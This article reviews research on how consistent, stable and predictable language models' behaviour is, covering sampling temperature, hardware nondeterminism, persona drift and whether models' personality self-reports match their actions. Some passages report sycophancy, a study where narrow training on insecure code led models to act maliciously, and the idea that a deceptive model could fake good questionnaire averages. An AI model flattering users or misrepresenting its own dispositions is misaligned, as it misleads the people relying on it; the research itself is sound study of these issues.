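# How predictable and stable language models' behaviour is when people rely on it for decisions or companionship

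## What a model's disposition is and why it can vary

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies build assistants and chatbots on these models, and people use them for company or for help with tasks such as judging whether a symptom needs a doctor, checking a lease or deciding what to do with savings. People who use them regularly come to expect certain behaviour, such as an assistant being cautious about medicines or a companion chatbot being as warm tonight as it was last week.

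Unreliability was also the concern about AI that people raised most often in a global study of over 80,000 people by the AI developer Anthropic, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The category included invented facts, inaccuracies and the burden of checking answers, so the complaint is mostly about wrong answers. Whether the same model will behave the same way tomorrow is a separate question, and distinguishing the two requires a few definitions.

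### Dispositions as probabilities

A *disposition* is a model's tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. It can be written as P(behaviour | context), the probability of the behaviour given the context. Calling a model "cautious" summarises many such probabilities. The same model might recommend seeing a doctor with probability 0.99 when an adult reports chest pain and 0.2 for a mild cold.

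Some researchers use the word *propensity* for much the same thing. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, as distinct from capabilities, which are what the model is able to do. The two need to be measured differently, because more capability helps on a task while more caution may not. In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, at $15 against $10 and $5, but an over-cautious model would take the first and a reckless one the third. The paper therefore models success as the product of two S-shaped curves, one that rises as the tendency leaves the "too little" region and one that falls as it enters "too much". Each model is placed at the point on the scale that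 best fits its successes and failures.

Propensities estimated this way on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) predicted behaviour on tasks that weren't used to estimate them, and adding capability scores improved the predictions. This is some evidence that models have real dispositions that can be used to predict their behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how models ordinarily behave, because the researchers had pushed the models towards each tendency and used deliberately easy questions to make it show.

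### Four properties that come apart

*Consistency* means giving the same answer or taking the same action when someone repeats or rewords a problem. *Stability* means keeping the same disposition across settings, over a long conversation or over time. *Predictability* is how well someone can forecast a model's behaviour in a new case from what they have already seen. A model can have all three properties and still be wrong.

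Lee and Park (2026) point out in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* that a model can be consistently wrong. A model that tells every person with crushing chest pain to lie down and rest is perfectly consistent. A model can also be right on average but vary from one run to the next. Multiple-choice tests make it easy to measure consistency and correctness separately. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), each answer is a single letter, so the researchers could record both whether the letter recurred and whether it was right.

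Stability does not guarantee consistency. A model that recommends seeing a doctor half the time, both this year and next, has a very stable disposition, but whether a particular user gets that advice still depends on chance.

A model can be sensitive to context and still be predictable. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models three tasks: steering a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. In each task the model first rated how risky the situation was and then chose an action, so the researchers could estimate the probability of each decision given the perceived risk. Decisions varied a good deal from case to case, but the models chose more cautiously when they perceived more risk. Someone who knew how a model's choices depended on perceived risk could predict much of its behaviour, provided they also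 knew how risky the model would rate the new case.

Engineers often use "predictability" more narrowly. Rabanser and colleagues and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) use it for whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Knowing this helps a person decide when to double-check an answer, but it doesn't help much in forecasting how warm a companion will be, because warmth has no success rate to compare with stated confidence.

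### How post-training sets the default

A language model is first trained to predict text from very large collections, after which it can continue almost any document in almost any voice. *Post-training* narrows this range. Developers train the model further on example conversations and on judgements, by people or other models, about which of several replies is better. This makes replies like the preferred ones more likely and, across many kinds of situation, produces the default character that users meet, which is polite, careful about medicine and perhaps warm. If the judges favour agreeable replies, post-training can also produce *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

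Post-training changes how likely a model is to respond in certain ways rather than installing rules, and training on one task can change behaviour on others. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which further training on a narrow task, writing insecure computer code, led models to behave maliciously in response to unrelated requests. Which behaviours improve also seems to depend on what developers train for. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become noticeably better at judging their own confidence and respecting safety constraints, but only slightly more consistent from run to run. They interpret this difference as a sign of what developers had aimed to improve.

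### Where the variation comes from

A model's behaviour can vary for several reasons. Chance and rounding affect which behaviour occurs on a given occasion. Differences in wording, instructions, history and surrounding software change the context. A new version of the model changes the probability of each behaviour in a given context, P(behaviour | context).

**Sampling and temperature.** At each step a model gives a score z to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or part of one. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

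pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. T is the *temperature*. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example of a customer-service model with four possible next steps, scored 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for passing the case to a human, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing the request.

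| Temperature | Look up order | Pass to human | Ask a question | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. Changing one setting, which most users never see, raises the refusal rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13.

**Rounding and server load.** Language models often give different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where they always pick the top-scoring token. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups, varying the type and number of graphics chips and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage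 points across the set-ups. The variation disappeared with a more exact number format. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). When two tokens are almost tied (at 46.65% and 46.64% in one of the paper's examples), that difference can decide which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

Researchers disagree about why the order of addition varies. Yuan and colleagues pointed to how the chip schedules parallel operations. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, rejects that part of their account. It argues that the same calculation on the same batch gives the same result every time, but that the chip splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, and batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The company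 sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. After engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch explanation, at least on the system they used. In a separate speed test, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to do a job that took the standard software 26.

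However, the 80 distinct texts represent fewer than 80 distinct behaviours. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical effects matter less for models whose token probabilities are near 0 or 1, and less for short answers, which have fewer tokens that could change. A borderline recommendation at the end of a long chain of reasoning is therefore about the worst case. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and still found that models which could solve a task often failed it on at least one run.

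Two people with the same problem rarely describe it in the same words. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", and found, surprisingly, that models handled broken tools better than paraphrased instructions. Question order also affects answers. When Tosato and colleagues shuffled the questions in personality questionnaires at temperature zero, individual answers from even the largest models they tested this way varied with a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

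**System prompt and assigned role.** A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the provider or operator places before the user's conversation. With different system prompts, the same model can act as a terse bank clerk on one site and an affectionate friend on another. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes using system prompts to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 on each propensity. A role can also change how much a model varies. In Tosato and colleagues' questionnaires, answers given in the role of a Buddhist monk were steadier than the plain assistant's, while answers given in a role based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia were less steady.

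**Conversation history and memory.** A model's next reply depends on everything already said in the conversation, including its own earlier answers. Lee and Park fed models' previous decisions back to them and measured how often the decisions then flipped. The rate ranged from 1% to 85% across individual models. It averaged 38.5% for the newer group, and fell to 6.9% when the prompt required the model to separate facts from assumptions and emotional signals before deciding. The scenarios were student decisions in Korean, and Lee and Park do not claim that the steadier decisions were better. Over long conversations, history can also produce *persona drift*, in which the model gradually moves away from the character it started with. Memory features carry the effect of history across sessions by inserting stored notes into the context, so two users who type the same question may give the model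 quite different inputs.

The **harness** is the software around a model, including its settings, memory and tools. It selects which documents to retrieve and which old messages to drop, and handles tool failures. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a repeated request is not a true repetition if the harness has assembled a different context for it. Fixing the random-number seed does not prevent this, because a web page or database can still change.

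**Model version.** The provider can replace the model, and may do so without telling users (a *silent update*). A *pinned version*, a named release that the provider says it will not change, removes this source of variation, but the harness can still change.

### A disposition of 0.9, worked through

Suppose a model advises seeing a doctor about a persistent cough with probability 0.9, and that each run is independent. If two people ask, the chance that only one of them gets this advice is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If one person asks every day for 30 days, the chance that the model fails to give it at least once is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. To bring that below 5%, the daily probability would have to exceed about 0.998. A regular user can therefore find a model erratic even if its tendency looks strong in a single test.

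The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. They would not be if all thirty questions were asked in one conversation, because each answer becomes context for the next. The calculation also assumes that 0.9 is the probability for this particular question. An average of 0.9 over a hundred questions could mean 0.9 on every question, in which case paired runs disagree 18% of the time. It could also mean that the model always recommends a doctor on 90 questions and never does on the other 10, in which case paired runs never disagree. Rabanser and colleagues make the same criticism of accuracy scores, which are the same whether a system always fails on certain tasks or fails equally often at random. Users can learn to work around consistent failures but not random ones.

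### Measures of steadiness

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which a model's answer changes between runs or wordings. It depends heavily on study design. In the cough example, it is 18% if researchers compare two runs, but about 41% if they count any change across five. Rabanser and colleagues use a related score, (2p − 1)², where p is the chance of success on a task. At p = 0.9, the score is 0.64, which is 1 minus twice the two-run flip rate.

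*Agreement with the most common answer* is the share of runs that give the model's usual response, 0.9 in the example. Sun and colleagues computed it among trials with similar perceived risk. Averaged over the three tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its usual decision 99.7% of the time, and xAI's Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time. The lowest possible value depends on the number of options, and is 50% when there are two.

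A *test-retest correlation* compares scores from two occasions. It is close to 1 when models keep roughly the same positions relative to one another. It would also be 1 if every model had become less cautious by the same amount, so it does not measure a shift that all of them share.

*Kendall's W* extends the idea to several settings and measures *rank stability*, that is, whether models keep the same order on a trait. Rank n models in each of m settings and add up each model's ranks. Let S be the sum of the squared differences between those totals and their mean. Without ties,

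W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Kendall's W is 1 if the models rank in the same order in every setting. If three models rank 1, 2, 3 in two settings and 2, 1, 3 in a third, their rank totals are 4, 5 and 9, with a mean of 6. The squared deviations from that mean add up to 14 (S), which gives a W of about 0.78. The average rank correlation between pairs of settings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of settings, or about 0.67 here.

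Converting W to an average correlation is useful because W can make rankings look more consistent than they are. With five settings, unrelated rankings give a W of about 0.2 on average, not 0. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ranked nine models on 11 traits in five deployment contexts and found a mean W of 0.66, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.58. For fear, the least stable trait, W was 0.36 and the average correlation was only 0.20.

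When a study compares only a few models, a single model can determine the result. Sun and colleagues report a W of 1.00 for risk attitude across their three tasks, but only after excluding Grok 4, which was the boldest of the six models in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Including it lowers W to about 0.62, based on the ranks they describe. Rank stability is mainly useful to someone choosing between models, whereas a person who already relies on one needs to know whether that model's behaviour has changed.

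### Delegated decisions and companionship

How stable a model needs to be depends on what a person uses it for. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the less people check a system's work, the higher the standard it should meet. For example, they say a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, yet unacceptable when it acts alone. Someone who delegates a decision needs the answer to be right and its substance to stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded, but tone hardly matters. This person should welcome an update that corrects a dangerous error, even though it changes the model's behaviour.

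*Companion use*, meaning regular use of a model for friendship, romance or emotional support, requires the model to keep a consistent manner and remember past conversations. Variation in wording is harmless or even part of the appeal, since few people would want the same sentences every evening. Users may experience an update that makes the model more accurate or less flattering as a loss if they feel that the companion is no longer the same one. Consistency can also be bad for the user, since a companion can be consistently sycophantic.

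When people delegate decisions to a model, even rare errors matter a great deal, because one wrong answer about chest pain can be enough to cause harm if the person acts on it. Someone who relies on a model for companionship will probably get over one cold reply, but probably not a lasting change in its usual warmth.

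## Personality questionnaires given to models

The easiest way to learn about a language model's dispositions is to give it a questionnaire. Psychologists have long used questionnaires to score people's descriptions of themselves on traits such as agreeableness, and researchers can put the same questions to a model thousands of times. A model's answers to questions about its own traits or preferences are its *self-reports*. They would be a convenient way to forecast behaviour if they stayed the same each time the questions were asked and matched the model's later behaviour.

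### How a model takes a personality test

Tosato and colleagues gave models two standard tests. The Big Five Inventory has 44 short descriptions, such as "Is talkative" and "Worries a lot", and measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to be anxious and moody). The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements about manipulation, self-importance and callousness, such as "Most people can be manipulated". People rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers average the ratings for each trait after reversing those for items that describe its opposite, such as "Tends to be quiet" for extraversion.

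A model gets the same statements as text. Tosato and colleagues told each model it was taking part in a psychological evaluation, showed it one statement at a time and asked for a single digit with no explanation. Some statements make little sense for software, such as "I have never gotten into trouble with the law", so the team also wrote versions for language models. For example, they changed "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the adapted statements varied about as much as answers to the originals, so the human-centred wording is probably not the main reason they vary.

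Researchers then repeat the test with something changed. They can shuffle or reword the statements, tell the model to play a character (a *persona*), or have it reason step by step before answering. They can also show or hide the conversation history, which contains the earlier part of the test. In Tosato and colleagues' usual set-up, each statement was a new turn in one long conversation, so the model's earlier ratings were part of the context for the next one. If each statement starts a new conversation instead, the order can't affect the ratings.

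In 2024, Kovač and colleagues studied how stable models' expressed values are. Much of the earliest work on model personality had relied on a single measurement, which can't show whether a second one would give a similar result.

### Shuffling and rewording the questions

Tosato and colleagues call their test framework PERSIST. They count 25 open models (ones whose weights anyone can download) and over 2 million responses. Their main measure of variability is the standard deviation of a model's ratings of one statement across runs, usually 250 runs with the statements in different orders:

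SD = √( Σᵣ (xᵣ − x̄)² / R )

Here xᵣ is the rating in run r, x̄ is the average rating and R is the number of runs. The team then averages this figure over all 71 statements.

An SD of 0.3, which even the largest model in the shuffling experiment exceeded, can reflect small changes in many ratings or large changes in a few. A model that rates a statement 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has an SD of 0.3 for that statement. A model would also average 0.3 if its ratings of 70% of the statements never changed and its ratings of the other 30% were split evenly between 2 and 4, which would be much more worrying. Trait scores should be steadier than single answers because they average several statements. If nine statements each varied independently with an SD of 0.3, their average would have an SD of 0.1. However, shuffling may push several answers in the same direction, in which case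 averaging helps less.

Larger models gave steadier answers and described themselves more favourably, as more open, conscientious and agreeable and less neurotic, manipulative and callous. Tosato and colleagues point out that the favourable scores could explain some of the steadiness, because ratings near the end of a scale can't vary much. On a scale from 1 to 5, an answer with average m can have a standard deviation of at most √((m − 1)(5 − m)), which is 2 for an average of 3 and about 0.87 for an average of 4.8. Evidence on the largest models is also limited, since only four models in this part of the study had 50 billion parameters or more, and only one, Llama 3.1 405B, had more than 400 billion.

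Tosato and colleagues found that answers varied more when they turned reasoning on in models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and that variation grew as they raised the reasoning effort in OpenAI's open models. They suggest that a model writes a different justification each time, which leads to a different rating. They ran this comparison at temperature 0.6 because reasoning models do badly at zero. Some of the extra variation may therefore come from drawing many more random tokens before the answer.

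In most of the models from Alibaba and OpenAI, reasoning also raised the probability the model assigned to the digit it gave as its answer. A model can therefore assign its answer a probability close to 1 in every run and still give different answers in different runs, so a high probability for one answer is poor evidence that the next will match it.

Seeing the earlier part of the test made answers much more variable in models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger models. Paraphrasing the statements added variation beyond that from shuffling in the four larger models, but had no clear effect in the smaller ones. Another model wrote the 100 versions of each statement and two of the researchers checked them, but even a careful paraphrase can slightly change a statement's meaning.

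Tosato and colleagues propose that inconsistency might be a sign of misalignment, since a deceptive model could fake a good average more easily than steady answers. Their evidence for this is weak. The schizophrenia persona raised variability, but an antisocial persona, which is closer to what people fear from a misaligned model, did not reliably do so. They also conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. Their experiment can't establish this, because they didn't compare current models with a different architecture that behaves more consistently.

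### Places and life events

A person's circumstances might affect their personality score, though question order should not. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a Big Five questionnaire before and after telling them that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had been through one of six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. Each trait was scored out of 60. The study covered four models and two agent frameworks, which let a model plan and act over several steps.

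Scores hardly changed over five repeats when the researchers described no circumstances, but they changed considerably when the researchers introduced an event. When the event was a divorce, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism. AutoGen, an agent framework that Yu and colleagues ran on the same model, scored nearly 20 points lower on conscientiousness in several of the places tested. The model's weights were the same with and without AutoGen, so the difference must have come from AutoGen's software and instructions.

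The reported sizes of these shifts call for caution because the paper's text and its table of average event effects are hard to reconcile. Yu and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4 lost more than 12 points on both conscientiousness and agreeableness after a divorce, but the table lists Claude's divorce effect as 0.071, the smallest value for any model and event. They use the same table to argue that models often react to life events at least ten times as strongly as people do.

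It's also unclear whether the shifts are a fault. The prompt told the model to take the described situation into account, so a model that answered as a newly divorced person might was following instructions. People who use a model as a companion would more likely worry that it becomes gloomy or withdrawn when they describe a divorce of their own. Yu and colleagues assigned the events to the model, so their results don't settle whether that happens.

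Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini preset personalities, which it followed closely: its extraversion score averaged 52.5 when the instructions called for high extraversion and 20.9 when they called for low. After a simulated divorce, neuroticism rose by up to 6.2 points in models with a low preset and fell by about 2.7 in those with a high one. Yu and colleagues interpret this as the preset controlling how a model reacts to stress. The limits of the scale probably explain part of the difference too, because the low preset began at 13.5 and the high one at 55.1, so each had room to move in only one direction.

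### Assigned characters in long conversations

Companion apps usually give the model a character that it is meant to keep throughout a long conversation. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, tested how well seven models do this, using ADHD symptoms, which psychologists already know how to rate. They told each model to be a person with low, moderate or high levels of these symptoms, and gave it no persona in a fourth condition. They worded each persona prompt in three ways with the same meaning.

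In the first experiment, which comprised 3,473 separate conversations, each model described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three other language models read the workday descriptions, without seeing the persona instructions, and filled in the observer's version of the questionnaire. Five psychologists also rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the three models (agreement coefficient 0.95 out of 1). The psychologists' ratings are a useful check because the three models could have agreed with one another while making the same mistake.

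Self-report scores differed clearly between the personas, averaging 1.2 for low, 18.5 for moderate and 29.0 for high. Persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance, while the model and the wording of the prompt each accounted for less than 1%. Most of the remaining 6.8% came from differences between runs under identical conditions.

The second experiment had 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each with a neutral partner that asked simple follow-up questions. The researchers took measurements after turns 6, 12 and 18.

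| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The models' descriptions of themselves hardly changed, but observers saw less and less of the character, so someone using only the questionnaire would have missed the change. For the high persona, the observers' score fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

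The persona instructions were still in the prompt when the model filled in its self-report questionnaire, so it could score well by matching its answers to them, however it had behaved in the conversation. The observers had only the conversation. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues give other reasons why observers' scores might fall. The conversation may have drifted to subjects where ADHD shows less, the bland partner may have given the model little to react to, and the rating models may judge long texts differently from short ones. Agreement among the raters did drop, from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. The decline in observers' scores is therefore good evidence that self-reports can miss a change, but weaker evidence that the persona itself was fading.

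Self-reports varied most in the condition without a persona (SD 4.45 points), which is closer to how most people use a general assistant. That figure pools seven models, whose individual SDs ranged from 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2. The models' self-reports also indicated a moderate level of ADHD symptoms, averaging 14.7, while the observers' ratings averaged 2.2, indicating almost none.

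### Why the verdicts differ

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) had already found self-reports fairly steady in *The Personality Illusion*, which compared six small models' answers to personality questionnaires before and after post-training. Afterwards, the models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less on five of six traits.

| Study | What changed between runs | Measure of stability | Verdict on self-reports |
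|---|---|---|---|
| Tosato and colleagues | Order, wording, reasoning, history | SD of each answer | Unstable, even in large models |
| Yu and colleagues | Described place or life event | Change in trait score | Stable until the situation changes |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | New conversations, prompt wording, number of turns | Spread of scores and share of variance | Stable |
| Han and colleagues | Sampling, temperature, system prompt | Variance compared with the same models before post-training | Steadier after post-training |

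These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tosato and colleagues mostly tested small open models, which gave less steady answers than the larger ones in their study. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used several leading commercial models and none known to have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Size can't fully explain the difference, though, because the largest of their models with a published size, DeepSeek V3.2, gave unusually variable self-reports when it had no persona. The prompts also differed. A detailed persona gives a model much more to base its answers on than a plain assistant has when asked whether it "can be tense".

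The choice of statistic probably matters as much as either. The SD of 0.3 in Tosato and colleagues' study, on a scale from 1 to 5, is 7.5% of the range. In *Stable Personas*, the SD for the high persona was 2.59 points on a 36-point scale, or 7.2% of the range, and the SD for the moderate persona was 11%. By this rough measure, the two studies found about the same variation, although *Stable Personas* calls self-reports highly stable and Tosato and colleagues call them persistently unstable. The comparison isn't exact, because the *Stable Personas* figures are for the sum of 12 answers, pooled across seven models and three prompts, whereas Tosato and colleagues looked at single answers from one model at a time.

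A share of variance also depends on how different the personas are. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues compared people with almost no ADHD symptoms and people with severe ones, and this wide gap raises the persona's share. If the personas had been half as far apart, with nothing else changed, the persona's share would have fallen from 92% to about 75% and the unexplained share would have risen from 7% to about 22%, even though the models' answers would have been just as erratic. The SD is therefore more useful for judging whether a particular answer will recur, while the share of variance is more useful to a researcher who needs to tell simulated characters apart.

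### Whether self-reports match behaviour

Even if a model's questionnaire answers never changed, they would not help predict its behaviour if it acted differently from what it reported. Han and colleagues tested whether answers matched behaviour in 12 post-trained models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model completed the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire, then did tasks that psychologists use to measure behaviour in people.

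In the risk task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over when good cards earned points and bad cards lost them. In the bias task, it paired names from two social groups with pleasant or unpleasant words. To measure honesty, the researchers asked factual questions and compared the model's confidence with its accuracy and with its confidence on a second look. To measure sycophancy, they recorded whether the model switched sides on a moral dilemma after seeing it again with a user's opposing opinion. They ran every task under three system prompts, at three temperatures and three times each, which gave 27 runs per condition.

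About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only about one link in eight was both significant and in the expected direction. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about 5% of links significant, so self-reports and behaviour may be related more often than the headline result suggests. But the links don't reliably run in the direction that a reader who knows human psychology would assume from a score for "agreeableness".

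Larger models did somewhat better. Their results went in the same direction as human research in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Alibaba's largest Qwen model. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

Personas widened the gap between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose enough to reliably indicate whether the persona was present. Sycophancy mostly did not indicate this, and risk-taking did not indicate whether models had been told to be self-controlled. At least one of the three styles of agreeable persona did make models more sycophantic, so personas had some effect on behaviour, but an inconsistent one.

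One objection is that a card game is very different from a questionnaire about being tidy or talkative. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the two kinds of test much more closely by basing the behavioural test on questionnaire statements. They began with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote them as statements about advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that an upset person should do so. They kept the 155 statements that worked in this form and had a model write 16 realistic requests for advice from each, with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked each scenario, and 2,262 remained. Ten people then chose the better action in each.

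The researchers put the scenarios to 25 models, 20 times each at temperature 1. Models answered in their own words but were instructed to commit to one action, and another language model recorded which action each reply recommended. The team checked 100 of these judgements by hand, and all were correct.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' advice with their self-reports using only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed. In other scenarios, almost any sensible adviser might give the same answer, whatever its general tendency. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Ranking the models by self-report also frequently gave a different order from ranking them by behaviour.

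The second result is more telling. The midpoint of a seven-point scale isn't equivalent to a 50% rate of impulsive advice, because that rate depends on which dilemmas the researchers chose. A model could also sincerely endorse "think before acting" and still recommend taking a particular opportunity. But a useful questionnaire should at least rank the more impulsive advisers above the less impulsive ones, and this one often didn't.

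Despite the mismatch, the models had fairly consistent dispositions when asked the same question repeatedly, which the questionnaire failed to detect. Even on dilemmas where people split evenly, a model's 20 replies matched its most common recommendation more than 91% of the time on average. Different models also tended to agree with each other, at rates of 83% or more, so a user who switches assistants for a second opinion may get the same advice.

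People didn't always agree with the models' advice, even when it was consistent. When at least 80% of people preferred one action, some leading models favoured the other in 15 to 20% of cases. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human raters said to wait, but xAI's Grok 4 said to book. The raters came mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, so their consensus is not a universal standard. Still, the advice to book would surprise someone who chose a model for its low self-rated impulsiveness.

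### Broad traits or specific intentions

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) ask whether *The Personality Illusion*, which much of the same team wrote, used the wrong questionnaire. They point out that Big Five traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20, which is equivalent to 4% of the variance. A similarly weak result in models would therefore be little evidence of a problem specific to models.

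One study used questions based on the *theory of planned behaviour*, which holds that people's behaviour follows from their intentions. Those intentions depend on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect and how much control they feel they have. The questions refer to a specific behaviour, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" for a card game, whereas a Big Five question would ask whether the respondent is a cautious person. In people, stated intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

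Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire, along with tasks on risk, sycophancy, honesty and bias. They varied whether the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. A model that has just written "I intend to resist pressure" may resist because those words are in its context, which would be *priming*. Or training may have given the model a tendency that shapes both its answer and its behaviour, which the researchers call a *common cause*. If the questionnaire is in a separate conversation, priming should disappear but the effect of a common cause should remain.

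When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. Across the three tasks other than the bias task, their average correlation with behaviour was 0.40, while the best Big Five trait for each task had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 Big Five correlations across all the models and tasks, three were statistically significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The first half of the reply is therefore right that broad traits were a bad predictor, and the earlier null result doesn't show that models' statements about themselves are always uninformative.

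Separating the conversations changed the results. The table gives the correlation between self-report and behaviour, and how consistent each was across the two set-ups.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
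| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the relationship disappeared. The models described themselves similarly in both set-ups, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. This strongly suggests priming, meaning that the questionnaire had been shaping the behaviour it was supposed to predict. For honesty, most of the relationship remained, which fits a common cause, although Kocielnik and colleagues call that interpretation provisional.

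The pattern is partly explained by a standard result in psychological measurement, that two measures can't correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their consistencies. For honesty this gives a ceiling of √(0.81 × 0.45), or about 0.60, and the observed correlation was 0.53. For bias the ceiling is about 0.71 and the observed strength was 0.66. For sycophancy the ceiling is essentially zero, so no questionnaire given in a separate conversation could have predicted the behaviour, however well written. The ceilings are approximate because the figures are averages over models and the two set-ups weren't identical. They still suggest that self-reports fail partly because some behaviour doesn't recur, which would be a problem even if models described themselves honestly.

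When a model stated a stronger intention to sort people without bias, it produced *more* stereotyped pairings, so its self-reports would mislead anyone who took them at face value. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. But in people, stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation of about 0.15 to 0.25, so the models' correlation of around −0.6 is a much stronger effect than the comparison suggests. A reliable reversal can in principle predict behaviour as well as a positive correlation can, but only if people know about it beforehand.

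The models also differed greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relationship across separate conversations when the researchers pooled the tasks. The large Qwen model, the one clear success in the team's earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models 30 different personas made their self-reports more consistent across conversations in 75% of cases, but the nine models that had failed still failed. On honesty, the personas weakened the relationship from 0.53 to 0.38.

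### Choosing a model by questionnaire

Someone choosing between assistants needs to know which one will behave more cautiously, honestly or warmly. Taubenfeld and colleagues come closest to testing whether self-reports can show this, because they compared the order of 25 models, and self-reports predicted it poorly. The correlations in Kocielnik and colleagues' study measure how one model's statements and actions vary together as its settings change, so even the 0.53 correlation for honesty doesn't show which of two models is more honest.

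Models' self-reports also tend to be similar and flattering. Post-training and greater size both make them more favourable, and all six systems in *PTCBench* had low to moderate neuroticism scores. A clinic comparing two assistants for answering patient questions could easily find that both score as careful on a questionnaire, and would learn more by testing them on the patient questions. Sun and colleagues' risk tasks, which record models' choices, are closer to what the clinic needs.

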